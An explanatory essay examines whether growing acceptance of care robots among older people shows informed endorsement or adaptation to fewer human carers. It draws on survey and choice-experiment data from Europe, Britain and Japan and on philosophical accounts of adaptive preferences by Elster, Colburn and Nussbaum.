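# Does growing acceptance of machine care show that people endorse it, or that they have adapted to it?

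## What acceptance, endorsement and adaptation mean

Machine care is care or company that an older person or patient gets wholly or partly from a robot or other automated system. Some people who refuse such a machine at first later tolerate it, use it and say they like it. This may be because they have learned what the machine does well, grown used to having it around, or stopped hoping for a human being instead. Developers, care providers and officials often read the change as approval. Whether it should count as approval depends on which of these happened, and the usual measurements do not distinguish between them.

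### The machines

A companion robot is designed mainly to provide company. The best known is Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of social robots in people's homes and put Paro's price at around $6,000, compared with $100 to $150 for most other animal-shaped robots. Larger robots that speak, move about and give reminders cost about $7,500 on average.

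Talking assistants range from ordinary smart speakers to ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop device that keeps older people company. Some machines do more than talk. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, a wheeled robot that a university laboratory is piloting with a couple in New Hampshire. It leads the husband, who has dementia, through exercises and prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

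Monitoring systems use sensors to alert staff when a resident has fallen or slipped out of bed. Lifting aids, some of which staff wear, help move frail people from bed to wheelchair. Both are common types of care technology in Japanese nursing homes, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre. But even monitoring, the most widely adopted care technology in Japan, was found in only 30 percent of residential facilities (Japan Research Institute, 2025).

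Ageing societies are buying these machines because they expect to run short of carers. *An Integrated Analysis of Factors Influencing Acceptance of Care Robots* (Yoon, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand for long-term care in South Korea will grow from 1.06 million people in 2023 to 2.62 million by 2043, while the supply of care workers will peak in the mid-2030s and then fall. Japan has a chronic labour shortage, and in 2024 its welfare ministry planned to extend its robot subsidies to equipment for dementia care and nutrition (The Japan Times, 2024).

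What a resident has to accept varies widely between machines. A lifting aid changes how a carer does a task, but the carer is still in the room. A talking companion can take up an hour that a person might otherwise have spent with the resident, so it raises the question of whether residents approve most sharply.

### How researchers measure acceptance

"Acceptance" has no settled meaning. *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI* notes that researchers often use it interchangeably with "acceptability" and "adoption". Thera, Ben Charif and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults*, define acceptance as willingness to adopt and use a technology. Heerink (2010), in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults*, defines it as actual use after an initial exploration, with more frequent use meaning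 more acceptance. The same people can therefore count as accepting a technology under one definition but not the other. Across the 29 studies that Thera and colleagues reviewed, attitudes were generally favourable but use was low. Here, acceptance means whatever a study measures, whether stated willingness, comfort, ratings, continued use or willingness to pay.

**Attitude scales** are the cheapest way to measure acceptance. People mark how far they agree with statements about a robot, and researchers add up or average the marks. Yoon and colleagues did this with 506 Koreans aged 60 and over, using nine statements and a five-point scale. Interviewers showed them pictures and short descriptions of robots for lifting, feeding, toileting, bathing, conversation and monitoring. Each person received a single total for care robots in general, so the total cannot show that someone would welcome a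 hoist but hate a robot in the bathroom. The strongest predictors of a high total were confidence in using technology and enthusiasm for it. Adding technology-related psychological factors to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 24 to 41 percent. A scale like this records a sincere reaction to an idea, but it also picks up how people feel about technology in general, and it cannot show how they would judge a robot after living with one.

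**The Technology Acceptance Model** is meant to explain such answers. Fred Davis introduced it in 1986, mainly for workplace computing. In the basic model, people's beliefs about how useful a system is and how easy it is to use together determine their intention to use it, and that intention predicts use. A later version for offices includes the statement that using the system will improve one's chances of a raise, which is of little use for studying care homes.

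Heerink therefore developed a version for older people and social robots, the Almere model. It keeps usefulness and ease of use and adds, among other things, trust, enjoyment, anxiety, and the sense of being with a social creature. Its questionnaire has several statements for most of these factors, such as "I find the robot scary" and "I think the robot is nice". Researchers average the answers for each factor, then use regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to the intention to use the robot and how well that intention predicts use.

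The model predicts use, within limits. In one trial, 30 older people played with iCat, a small cat-faced robot, for about three minutes and filled in the questionnaire. The robot then stood in a care institution's tea room for a week. In a second trial, another 30 people had Steffie, an on-screen guide, on their home computers for ten days. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010), the journal paper on the model, reports that it accounted for 59 to 79 percent of the variation in people's intentions and 49 to 59 percent of the variation in their use. But people used the machines little, averaging just over five minutes each with iCat and 34 minutes with Steffie. When Heerink pooled the two trials, which differed in machine and setting, the model explained 29 percent of the variation in minutes of use.

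Answers to the statements within each Almere factor have not always been consistent in other studies either. In *Measuring Older People's Attitudes Towards Personal Robots*, Petrie and Samaddar showed 249 people in the UK one-minute videos of three robots and gave them an adapted Almere questionnaire. They tested 11 of its factors for internal consistency, meaning whether people who agreed with one statement about, say, ease of use also tended to agree with the others. Only six factors passed for all three robots, one of them marginally. Videos are a poor basis for judging ease of use, so the format may partly explain the failures.

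None of the questionnaire's statements concerns what else the person could have. For the question of approval, this gap matters more than the questionnaire's statistics, because somebody can agree that a robot is useful, pleasant and convenient without revealing whether they would rather have a visitor. The questionnaire does cover pressure from others, with the statement "I think the staff would like me using the robot", and the model treats that pressure as one more cause of acceptance.

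**Hours of use** show what people do with a machine and avoid the problem of polite answers, but they are hard to interpret as approval or disapproval. In seven of the 39 home studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, carers or researchers encouraged or told people to interact with the robot. In eight, having few social ties or little independence made use more likely, so hours can rise because a person is lonely. Low use doesn't necessarily mean disapproval either. People with more computer experience made less use of Steffie, which explained things like email and ticket machines, probably because they needed it less.

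**Willingness to pay** is the highest price a person would give for the machine. People are less likely to overstate their interest when they have to spend real money. The sum also depends on their income, which alternatives are available and what those cost. Brenda Marquis, the wife in the New Hampshire couple, started looking into robots because she could not recruit enough home carers. A high offer from someone in her position would be good evidence that she needed help, but much weaker evidence that she preferred a robot to an aide. A refusal to pay may only mean that the machine is too expensive, and in a care home the resident is usually not the buyer.

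### Several meanings of one "yes"

Endorsement is a favourable judgement that a person makes when they have relevant information and a real alternative, and that they would keep on reflection. People usually mean this when they say that residents "approve" of a robot.

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had experience of the alternatives. It can differ from what the person now says they prefer. Someone who has never used a companion robot may firmly reject it and still have an informed preference for it, or the reverse.

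An adaptive preference is one that a person has because their options are limited, usually without noticing why they have it. A person's option set is the alternatives really open to them when they choose. When that set shrinks, people may come to want what remains. Such a preference is sincere, and philosophers disagree about when it should still carry weight.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's reaction to something they encounter repeatedly. A resident who was annoyed by a bed sensor in its first week may not notice it by the tenth, even if their view of its worth has not changed. In the mere-exposure effect, people tend to like something more simply because they have encountered it often.

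Suppose four care home residents all tick "agree" for the Almere questionnaire's statement "I think it's a good idea to use the robot", and so get the same score. Anna has had a month with the robot and a month of extra staff visits, and on balance prefers the robot, so her answer is endorsement. Ben disliked the robot's voice but no longer notices it and sees no reason to object, so his answer reflects habituation. Carla used to want company in the evenings, gave up on getting it, and now thinks the robot is a fine idea, so hers is an adaptive preference. Dev has never used the robot but would choose it over the alternatives if he tried them all, so his answer happens to match his informed preference, although he has little basis for it yet. A fifth resident might tick "agree" to please the interviewer, a bias that Thera and colleagues consider possible in most of the studies they reviewed.

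People also mix endorsement and adaptation. Carla may have discovered things she values about the robot and given up on visitors too.

### The resident who changed her mind

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old care-home resident refuses a talking companion robot in January. Over the following months, evening visits from staff fall from five a week to two, and she begins to use the robot. In July she says she would miss it.

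Her acceptance has risen by any of the usual measures. Her refusal in January may not be a better guide to her true opinion than her acceptance in July, because she had not yet tried the robot and may have pictured something colder or more childish than what she got. If she has since found that it reads the news to her clearly and repeats things when she asks, her July view rests on better information.

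When she said in July that she would miss the robot, she was comparing evenings with it to evenings without it. By then, no staff came on five evenings a week, up from two in January. Her remark is therefore good evidence that the robot improves the evenings she now has. It doesn't show whether she would choose the robot over the three lost visits or want both, because nobody has offered her either option. To find out, the home would have to restore the visits for a while and ask again, or at least ask her plainly which she would choose.

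### Who relies on the answer

If the care home's managers cite the July remark to show that two visits are enough, they are justifying the cut with a preference that the cut may have produced. However, Stanford University (2026) reported on research in nursing homes which found that robots ease labour shortages without necessarily displacing workers or lowering the quality of care. The resident's home might have lost its evening staff anyway, in which case the robot is a partial remedy and her gratitude is reasonable. Even then, her remark is weak evidence on whether the home should hire again when it can.

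Similarly, a government that sets out to raise acceptance of care robots cannot treat the rise as independent evidence that its spending was wise. VoxEU's *Robots and labour in the service sector* reports that Japan's national Robot Plan aimed to raise the share of people who want to use robots in providing care from 60 to 80 percent, and that by the 2018 fiscal year 36 of the country's 47 prefectures subsidised robots for nursing homes. What a rise in acceptance shows depends a lot on how the government brings it about. Yoon and colleagues recommend about four weeks of practical sessions, with individual coaching for people who are reluctant. This practice gives people some of the experience that an informed preference requires, but it also makes the robot familiar, and familiarity alone can raise the acceptance score.

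Designers have commercial reasons to care about the score. *The Italian version of the unified theory of acceptance and use* reports that users abandon a third of assistive technologies within a year, and concludes that making robots as acceptable as possible is among the most important goals of robotics. If a machine learns, developers can train it to pursue such a goal. An alignment target is what developers train or design an AI system to serve, such as its users' preferences. If a company adjusts a talking companion to earn higher user ratings, those ratings are the target in practice, whatever caused people to give them. The resident's July remark would then count as a success for the robot, and the company's data would not show the visits she lost.

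## Whether acceptance of machine care has grown

The resident in the hypothetical case came to accept her robot within six months, but it is much less clear that the public has become more accepting. In Europe, general approval of robots fell during the 2010s, and comfort with robots in elder care started low and stayed low.

### Europe since 2012

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, included questions about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared the answers of 80,396 people aged 15 and over in 27 countries. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine, such as a co-worker on a factory floor or a robot cleaner, that can help people with everyday tasks without constant guidance.

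The general approval score combined answers to three questions: whether people viewed robots positively, whether they thought robots were good for society, and whether they thought robots were necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. People also rated how comfortable they would feel with robots in particular roles. All scores run from 0 to 9, with higher scores being more favourable.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
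|---|---|---|---|
| General approval of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Comfort with robots for elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Comfort with a robot performing surgery | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Comfort with travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

General approval fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. That is a small change, though Gnambs and Appel note that campaigns designed to change attitudes typically achieve about as much. Comfort with care robots fell by only three hundredths of a standard deviation. With more than 26,000 people in each wave, even trivial differences are statistically detectable, so this result is best read as no real change in opinion on care robots. Comfort with robots at work fell the most, perhaps because of news coverage about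 robots taking jobs.

Psychologists had reasons to expect approval of robots to rise and reasons to expect it to fall. People might fear robots less as they grow familiar with them. But people can also like a technology while it is remote and become wary as it nears everyday use, because they then give its drawbacks more weight. The fall in general approval fits the second idea. The small rises in approval for robot surgery and driverless cars don't fit it well, since both were coming closer to everyday use at the time.

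Each wave involved different people, so the averages cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The interviewers also did not establish what kind of robot people were picturing. If people thought of factory arms in 2012 and humanoid carers in 2017, scores could have fallen even if public opinion of both machines had stayed the same.

Eurobarometer interviewers returned to the subject in spring 2024, questioning 26,415 people. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 63 percent thought robots and AI were a good thing for society, down five points from 2017, and 62 percent viewed their use at work positively, up one point. The 2024 survey focused on employment, so it doesn't add to the series on elder care.

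### Britain and Japan

British opinion of care robots seems to have cooled. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a survey of 4,010 adults in Great Britain, each of whom rated either robotic care assistants or robotic vacuum cleaners. The researchers subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit that person expected. For care assistants, the average result was positive.

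The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, repeated the survey in late 2024 with 3,513 people across the United Kingdom. This time the average for care assistants was −0.07. The institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 55 percent saw a benefit and 58 percent were concerned. Across the technologies in both surveys, expected benefits had stayed fairly stable while concern had grown. By far the most common worry about care assistants, selected by 82 percent of people, was that patients would miss out on human contact.

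A score of −0.07 is so close to zero that it indicates a divided public rather than a hostile one. The institute also advises caution about the trend, because the two surveys sampled different people and only the second included Northern Ireland. Another reason for caution is that the share of people who had heard of robotic care assistants fell from 32 to 24 percent between the surveys. People seldom forget within two years that a technology exists, so differences in the samples or the wording probably explain some of that fall, and could explain some of the change in opinion too.

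Acceptance of care robots has risen in a series of survey results from Japan. *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* describes a survey by a Tokyo company that provides care for older people and first asked about care robots in 2011. The result was the most favourable up to that point: 13.1 percent said they would like to receive care from robots, another 71.2 percent said they would accept it if someone recommended it, and 14.7 percent were opposed.

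Most of that favourable majority would go along with a recommendation. They may trust professional advice, which is a good reason to accept a hoist or a sensor. But their answer is weak evidence of what they would choose for themselves, and weaker still if the recommendation came from a short-staffed care home. The 13.1 percent who actively want robot care are a better guide to enthusiasm.

In a June 2026 press article, *People are warming up to robots at work*, Hale (2026) wrote that support for workplace robots was growing, while trust remained low for jobs that require empathy. The article's figures came from Hexagon, a measurement-technology company, which commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) is good evidence about where people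 want robots, but it contains no earlier figures for comparison, so it provides no evidence that support has grown. Hexagon also has an interest in the contrast it draws, because it sells technology to factories and its announcement argues that robots should spread through industry first.

This evidence does not show a general rise in acceptance of machine care. Acceptance may still grow among people who live with a robot for months, but national samples include very few of them.

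### Why current figures range from 12 to 65 percent

The most informative recent figures come from a choice experiment by Bertrand Achou and colleagues, whose summary Cowen (2026) reproduces in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* The researchers asked 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 to choose between two nursing homes. Human carers did everything in one home, while in the other, robots and information technology did a substantial share of either the communication, the monitoring or the help with moving about. The homes were otherwise identical.

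People chose the home with robots in 65 percent of the choices. On average, they were willing to pay 8 percent more than the typical nursing-home fee to live there.

In Hexagon's survey, by contrast, 71 percent of adults preferred that a human care for the sick, the elderly or children, while 12 percent preferred a robot. Robots had less support for this than for any other task in the survey. In the United Kingdom, the split was 82 percent to 5, according to CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving*.

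Nationality and age may explain part of the gap, since Hexagon questioned adults in countries from Brazil to South Korea and Achou and colleagues questioned only older Japanese people. The questions probably explain more. People who chose the robot home in the Japanese experiment kept their human carers for everything outside one area, while Hexagon's respondents had to choose either humans or robots for all care. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quotes, similarly says that most people refuse to be "cared for by a robot" but welcome technology that helps them stay independent at home, though the machine may be the same in both cases.

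So someone can belong to both the 65 percent and the 71 percent, because they can want a robot among their carers without wanting it to replace the human ones. The 65 percent figure does not show support for replacing staff, because the question Achou and colleagues asked to get it was not about replacement.

Their design comes closer to testing endorsement than an attitude scale does, because people could choose a human instead of the robot. But they were making a hypothetical choice between descriptions, and many will have had little idea of what it is like to be lifted or monitored by either a person or a machine. Some may also have filled in details, for instance by assuming that a home with robots would be newer or that its staff would have more time to talk.

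The same doubt applies to the 8 percent. It is easier to offer a higher fee in an internet survey than to pay one every month. A rough calculation by Achou and colleagues suggests that the benefits of these technologies could far exceed their costs, especially for mobility aids. If they valued those benefits by what people said they would pay, the result depends on how well people can judge a kind of care that most of them have not yet received.

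### Differences by type of care

Achou and colleagues found the most support for robots that help with mobility, less for monitoring robots and the least for communication robots. This result is stronger than the overall figure of 65 percent because the researchers assigned the area of care at random. People who considered a mobility robot should have resembled those who considered a communication robot in age, income and general liking for technology, so the difference in their choices comes from the type of care.

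Other groups surveyed rank tasks in a similar order. In Hexagon's survey, 68 percent of adults would rather have a robot than a human lift and transport heavy items, and 52 percent would prefer a robot for monitoring hazards, compared with the 12 percent for caregiving. The lifting and monitoring are workplace tasks, and moving a crate differs from moving a person, but the preference for machines in physical work is consistent across the surveys.

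In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers gave better ethical ratings to robots that assist mobility than to robots that help patients into bed or monitor vital signs. The study's explanation is that people tend to imagine a mobility robot as something the patient wears that supports the patient's own movement. A robot that puts someone to bed takes over the task. Physical contact cannot explain the difference in ratings, because all three kinds of robot deal directly with a patient's body.

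The two groups differed on monitoring. Older Japanese people ranked it in the middle, while the caregivers often associated it with ethical harm. They were answering different questions, since a person can choose a home with sensors and still think constant observation does moral harm. A caregiver may also have seen how residents behave when they know a machine is monitoring them, which a healthy 60-year-old has not.

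Surveys that lump these machines together lose most of this information. In the Eurobarometer, people rated how comfortable they would be with a robot providing "services and companionship" to elderly and infirm people, so somebody who wanted the services but dreaded the companionship had to give a single rating for both. The British surveys were too narrow. The 2024 version described robots that carry out physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, so its results do not measure opinion of companion robots. Even so, people's main concern was the loss of human contact, presumably because the carer who helps somebody out of bed also talks to them.

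Measured acceptance can also rise without anyone changing their opinion of any machine, because people may start to picture a different machine when they hear "care robot". Suppose that 80 percent of people accept mobility robots and 50 percent accept talking companions. If half the public pictures a mobility robot and half a talking companion, measured acceptance will be 65 percent. If mobility robots then become common and four in five people picture those, it will rise to 74 percent. A government that subsidised lifting aids could cause such a rise and take it as public approval of companion robots.

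The choice experiment suggests that people enter old age wanting companion robots least, although these are the machines that can most easily replace a visitor. If care home residents later come to like them, the change could reflect either learning or resignation.

### Who gives the answers

Most people who answer these surveys have never used a care robot. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute left out a question about personal experience of robotic care assistants because few people would have any. In 2024, three-quarters of the British public had not heard of these assistants. National figures therefore describe what non-users expect, and those expectations could be too positive or too negative.

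To reach people closer to the subject, researchers at Chiba University surveyed older adults, families, care staff and robot developers in Japan about robots for home care. The university reports 4,890 participants, but the results come from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers, about a quarter of that total. If the rest did not reply, the results may lean towards people interested in robots.

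People under 65 were the most willing to use a home-care robot, both for their own care and for a family member's. Being willing to use a robot for a relative is different from being willing to be cared for by one. A daughter who would use a robot to look after her father is reasonably thinking partly of her own free time and the physical strain of caring for him, but he would spend the day with it. When a survey counts relatives and older people together as "users", a rise in the total could come entirely from the relatives.

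Age has a similar effect in Europe. Gnambs and Appel found that comfort with robots for the elderly and infirm fell by 0.18 points for each extra decade of age, after controlling for sex, education and occupation. A 75-year-old would on average score about 0.7 points lower than a 35-year-old. The effect is modest, but it means an average for all adults slightly overstates comfort among the people most likely to need such care soon.

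Countries with larger shares of older people nevertheless held somewhat more favourable views of robots in general. Gnambs and Appel suggest that this is because ageing societies are short of younger workers. If they are right, people of every age in such a country may welcome robots because they expect human help to run short. Their approval would then partly reflect adaptation, even before any of them had used a robot.

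If having few options were enough to make people approve of care robots, people on lower incomes should be among the most approving, because they can afford less human care. In the 2024 British survey, 48 percent of them thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial, compared with 55 percent of the public. This is rough evidence against a simple version of the adaptation explanation. It doesn't rule out adaptation among people who already need care, because most respondents did not yet face the choice.

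*Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) describes a comparison by Coco and colleagues in which Japanese care personnel rated robots as more useful than Finnish personnel did, and more of the Finns expressed fear about the introduction of robots. Staff have their own stake, since a robot may spare them an injury or threaten their job. Nurses who approve of a machine are well informed about what it does, but they know much less directly how it feels to be the patient.

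*Exploring perceptions toward home care robots for older people* extends the comparison to potential users in Finland, Ireland and Japan, and a later study from Chiba University examines what influences older adults' and caregivers' willingness to use them in the same three countries. These comparisons matter because so much of the evidence is Japanese and might reflect an unusual national fondness for robots, although Gnambs and Appel found no conclusive support for that belief in earlier research. They cite one study in which Australians were more positive than Japanese people. Sex differences also vary between surveys. European women were about 0.7 points less comfortable with care robots than men were, whereas women in the Chiba survey were slightly more positive than men.

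The 83 developers in the Chiba survey were the smallest group and the one with the most influence over the machines. They were mainly concerned with safety and privacy. Users cared about privacy too. About 80 percent would let healthcare professionals use their voice recordings, vital signs and similar data in research, but only 40 to 50 percent would give the same data to robotics companies. A single acceptance score can't show whether someone who is willing to use a robot also trusts the company that makes it.

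### Exposure and approval

People who know more about robots tend to like them more. In the Japanese choice experiment, those who had already heard of care robots were more likely to choose the home that used them and would pay more for it. In the British survey of 2022/23, people who had heard of robotic care assistants were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the concerns. Participants in the Chiba survey who followed news about robots were more willing to use one. In the Eurobarometer, 82 percent of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60 percent of those without.

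Approval of robots could easily lead to exposure rather than result from it. People who are keen on robots read about them, buy them and volunteer to try them, while people who dislike them keep away. Other characteristics may also make people both more approving of robots and more likely to encounter them. In Europe, men, people with more education and white-collar workers were all more favourable to robots, and some of these groups may also have had more chances to use one. Developers therefore can't assume that showing people the machines will win them over.

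The kind of exposure also matters. A person with "experience of robots" may own a robotic vacuum cleaner or work beside a welding arm. Being pleased with a robotic vacuum cleaner gives someone little reason to want a machine for company. Knowledge can also make people more wary. British people who were aware of targeted advertising on social media were more likely to find it concerning than beneficial. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute concluded that raising awareness alone would not necessarily raise trust.

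Experience of care could have the opposite effect to awareness of robots. *Attitude Survey on Nursing-care Service*, a Japanese study, separated older people with no experience of care from family carers and professionals, because such experience was expected to affect attitudes. Somebody who has washed and fed a parent may doubt that a machine could do it, or may very much want one that can. Even if people with such experience proved less willing to use robots, that would not show that the experience was the cause, because they would probably be older than average, and older people in the Chiba survey were less willing anyway.

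Changes over time do not settle the matter. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that the share of Europeans with a positive view of robots fell from 70 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2014, even though more of them had personal experience of robots by then. This decline does not refute the idea that experience of robots increases approval, because the expected gain could be small. Even if experience explained the whole 22-point gap between people with and without it, a five-point rise in the share of people with experience would have raised the overall figure by only about one point, which some other influence could have hidden.

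Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. In China, where 75 percent of adults have encountered a robot in real life, 63 percent would be comfortable with one at home. In the United Kingdom, which had the lowest exposure of the nine countries in Hexagon's survey, 32 percent would be. But the two countries differ in many ways besides exposure to robots. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to live with or without a robot, then ask everyone in both groups the same questions, including those who gave the robot back.

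## When a preference shaped by circumstances still counts

An experiment that gave robots to some people at random could show whether living with one makes people like it, but not whether anyone should act on that liking. Circumstances partly shape almost every preference, since people tend to enjoy the food they grew up with and the work they were able to get. Philosophers have tried to say which of these preferences others should take at face value and which they should distrust. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about the resident who refused a companion robot in January, lost three of her five weekly evening visits, and said in July that she would miss the machine.

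### The fox and the grapes

Much of the debate responds to the social theorist Jon Elster. In *Sour grapes* (1982), he discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose somebody is sharing out the grapes and wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Leaving the fox out seems to frustrate no preference, because he doesn't want any grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would not get them, so his preference cannot justify leaving him out. The same argument applies to care-home managers who defend a cut in visits by pointing out that residents no longer ask for them.

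The fox also wrongly believes the grapes are sour. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), Richard Holton points out that the fox could have avoided this mistake by ceasing to want them. Similarly, a resident might wrongly remember the evening staff as rude, or she might remember them accurately but no longer care whether they come. Staff can correct a false memory, but they cannot correct a changed desire in the same way.

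Preferences can also change through learning, when people try something and find out what it is like. Or people can notice that they are frustrated and train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can leave a person both happier and free. Adaptation happens without the person's awareness and is driven by the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. It also differs from manipulation, because it can happen whether or not anyone intends it. Managers may benefit when residents grow content with fewer visits, but the residents adapt because hoping for visits that never come is painful.

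Adaptation sometimes has recognizable effects. According to Elster, it usually makes people think less of what they cannot have, while character planning aims to make them appreciate what they can. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could get. A resident who says "I never cared for those visits" therefore sounds more like someone who has adapted than one who says "I'm making the best of my evenings". But these are only tendencies, and Elster thinks that in general we can distinguish adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the preference formed.

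The freedom to do otherwise is a stronger safeguard. If the resident wants the robot and knows that she could have a visit instead, a lack of alternatives cannot have shaped her wish, though other influences could have, such as a desire to please the staff. Nobody has offered her that choice, but Elster describes weaker evidence that doesn't depend on an offer. The more a person's wants go beyond what is available, the less likely it is that the available options shaped them. So praise for the robot is more credible from a resident who still complains about the lost visits than from one who has stopped asking to see anybody.

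A home that measures success by satisfaction could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. Elster cites a classic finding that American soldiers in services with better promotion prospects were more frustrated about promotion. Good prospects may have raised their hopes too high. Or soldiers with poor prospects may have stopped wanting promotion, while better prospects freed others from that resignation. Similarly, if a home restored its evening visits, complaints about visits might rise because residents who had given up would start to hope again. Elster argues that becoming free to want more can be worth some loss of contentment, so the complaints would not show that restoring the visits was a mistake.

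### When the lost option returns

Elster's best-known test for telling learning from adaptation uses the example of a farm labourer. The economist Amartya Sen had observed that a labourer who is reluctant to move to the city may not always dislike it. If he moves and comes to prefer city life, he may have learned what it offers, or he may have grown used to it and resigned himself. Elster imagines sending him back to the countryside to find out which. He should go on preferring the city if he learned something, but his preference should revert if he only adapted.

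The test matters because if someone has lived in both places and steadily prefers one, that is a reason to think it suits them better. If people simply come to prefer whichever place they are in, their preferences cannot help anyone decide where they should live. Elster therefore suggests that a society could let people try alternatives without committing themselves, although he worries that people constantly moved around for this purpose would end up with "less character".

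The equivalent for the resident would be to restore the five weekly visits for a few months and leave the robot in her room. Suppose she also says in July that she no longer cares about visits. If she wants them again once they resume and loses interest in the robot, she had probably adapted. If she still prefers the robot on evenings when somebody is free to sit with her, she has probably learned something about it or come to depend on it.

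She might also welcome the visits and go on using the robot on the other two evenings. That would be a good result for the robot, and it would suggest that she had always regarded it as second best and had never adapted to losing the visits. Hours of use are a poor measure for a reversal test, because her use would fall when the visits returned even if her opinion of the robot had not changed. The home would have to ask how she ranks a visit, the robot and an evening alone, both before and after the change.

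Elster warns that the test can mislead, because a lasting preference may come from addiction instead of learning, and people can lose a preference they had learned. The resident might forget how clearly the robot reads the news if she goes long enough without using it. In practice, she might also expect the home to withdraw the visits again in the autumn. She would then have good reason not to grow attached to them, and her coolness toward the visits would look like a settled preference for the machine.

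Elster also proposes, "quite tentatively", a formal condition for autonomous preferences. A change in the available options may make someone indifferent between two things, or give them a preference where they had none, but it should not reverse a strict preference. A fox who used to prefer raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch because he has given up on grapes.

The resident seems to break this condition, because in January she preferred an evening alone to one with the robot, and by July she preferred the robot. But she had tried the robot in the meantime, and experience can legitimately reverse a preference. The condition would count against her only if the home had ruled out learning as the cause of the change. On Elster's account, then, her July remark is inconclusive until she has had a real chance to choose the visits again.

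### Reasons that stay hidden

Elster objects that adaptation undermines autonomy, but he admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds the objection circular. If autonomy is whatever is left after removing adaptation and other suspect processes, it cannot explain why those processes are suspect. The problem also cannot be merely that adaptation is unconscious, because people seldom decide to be hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten their autonomy.

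Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. People decide for themselves when they would judge, on reflection, that what they pursue is valuable, and when that reflection is independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference once they knew about it.

Colburn borrows an example about a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. If they find out about the adverts, they have to explain their desire differently. They may discover reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, or disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. But they cannot sincerely want it for its taste while accepting that the adverts are the only reason they want it. Likewise, the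 fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

Whether the resident's verdict counts therefore depends on whether she could still hold it if she knew what had shaped it. If she says, "I like the robot because hardly anyone comes in the evening, and it's better than silence," the lack of visits has shaped her preference, but she knows this and can still keep that preference. If she says instead that she has always preferred machines to chatty staff, and she believes this only because the staff stopped coming, the influence is covert, and Colburn would say that she did not decide for herself.

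This account is more precise than Elster's, and staff could apply it without restoring any visits. Many preferences would also pass its test, including those of people who have been treated badly and know exactly why their options are poor. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient, so a resident does not endorse her situation just by understanding it fully.

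### Contentment under deprivation

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start instead from the problem that people in bad conditions may report more satisfaction than those conditions warrant, in which case a policy that aims at satisfaction will neglect them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's fox as only one form of this adaptation. Someone who has never known anything better may be content without having rejected something out of reach, as the fox did.

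The capability approach, developed by Sen and Nussbaum, judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences, including many that women have about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She compares people's situations with a list of central human capabilities. One of these is affiliation, the ability to live with other people and take part in social life.

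If the resident can no longer count on human company in the evening, her contentment does not show that she has enough of this capability. To find out, the home would have to look at her whole week. Two evening visits might be enough if she has lunch with friends and her daughter comes on Sundays, but they would be far too few if her only other contact is a carer helping her to dress. Her fondness for the robot would be much the same in both cases, so under Nussbaum's approach it would not be evidence of whether she has enough company.

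This can seem paternalistic, because a philosopher's list appears to overrule an 82-year-old's judgment about her own evenings. Nussbaum replies that the political goal is to give people capabilities, which they may choose not to use. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, could eat. Likewise, the home should make sure that the resident can have company, but she may then send the visitor away and talk to the robot.

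The reply is convincing about offers that cost little, but less convincing when money is limited. A home that pays somebody to be available for visits a resident does not want cannot spend that money on the physiotherapy the resident keeps asking for. Someone has to decide which capabilities come first, and the resident may disagree. Nussbaum accepts that the approach avoids paternalism only "to some extent". The list's idea of choice is also demanding, since it emphasises a kind of critical reasoning that many people do not use in their own lives.

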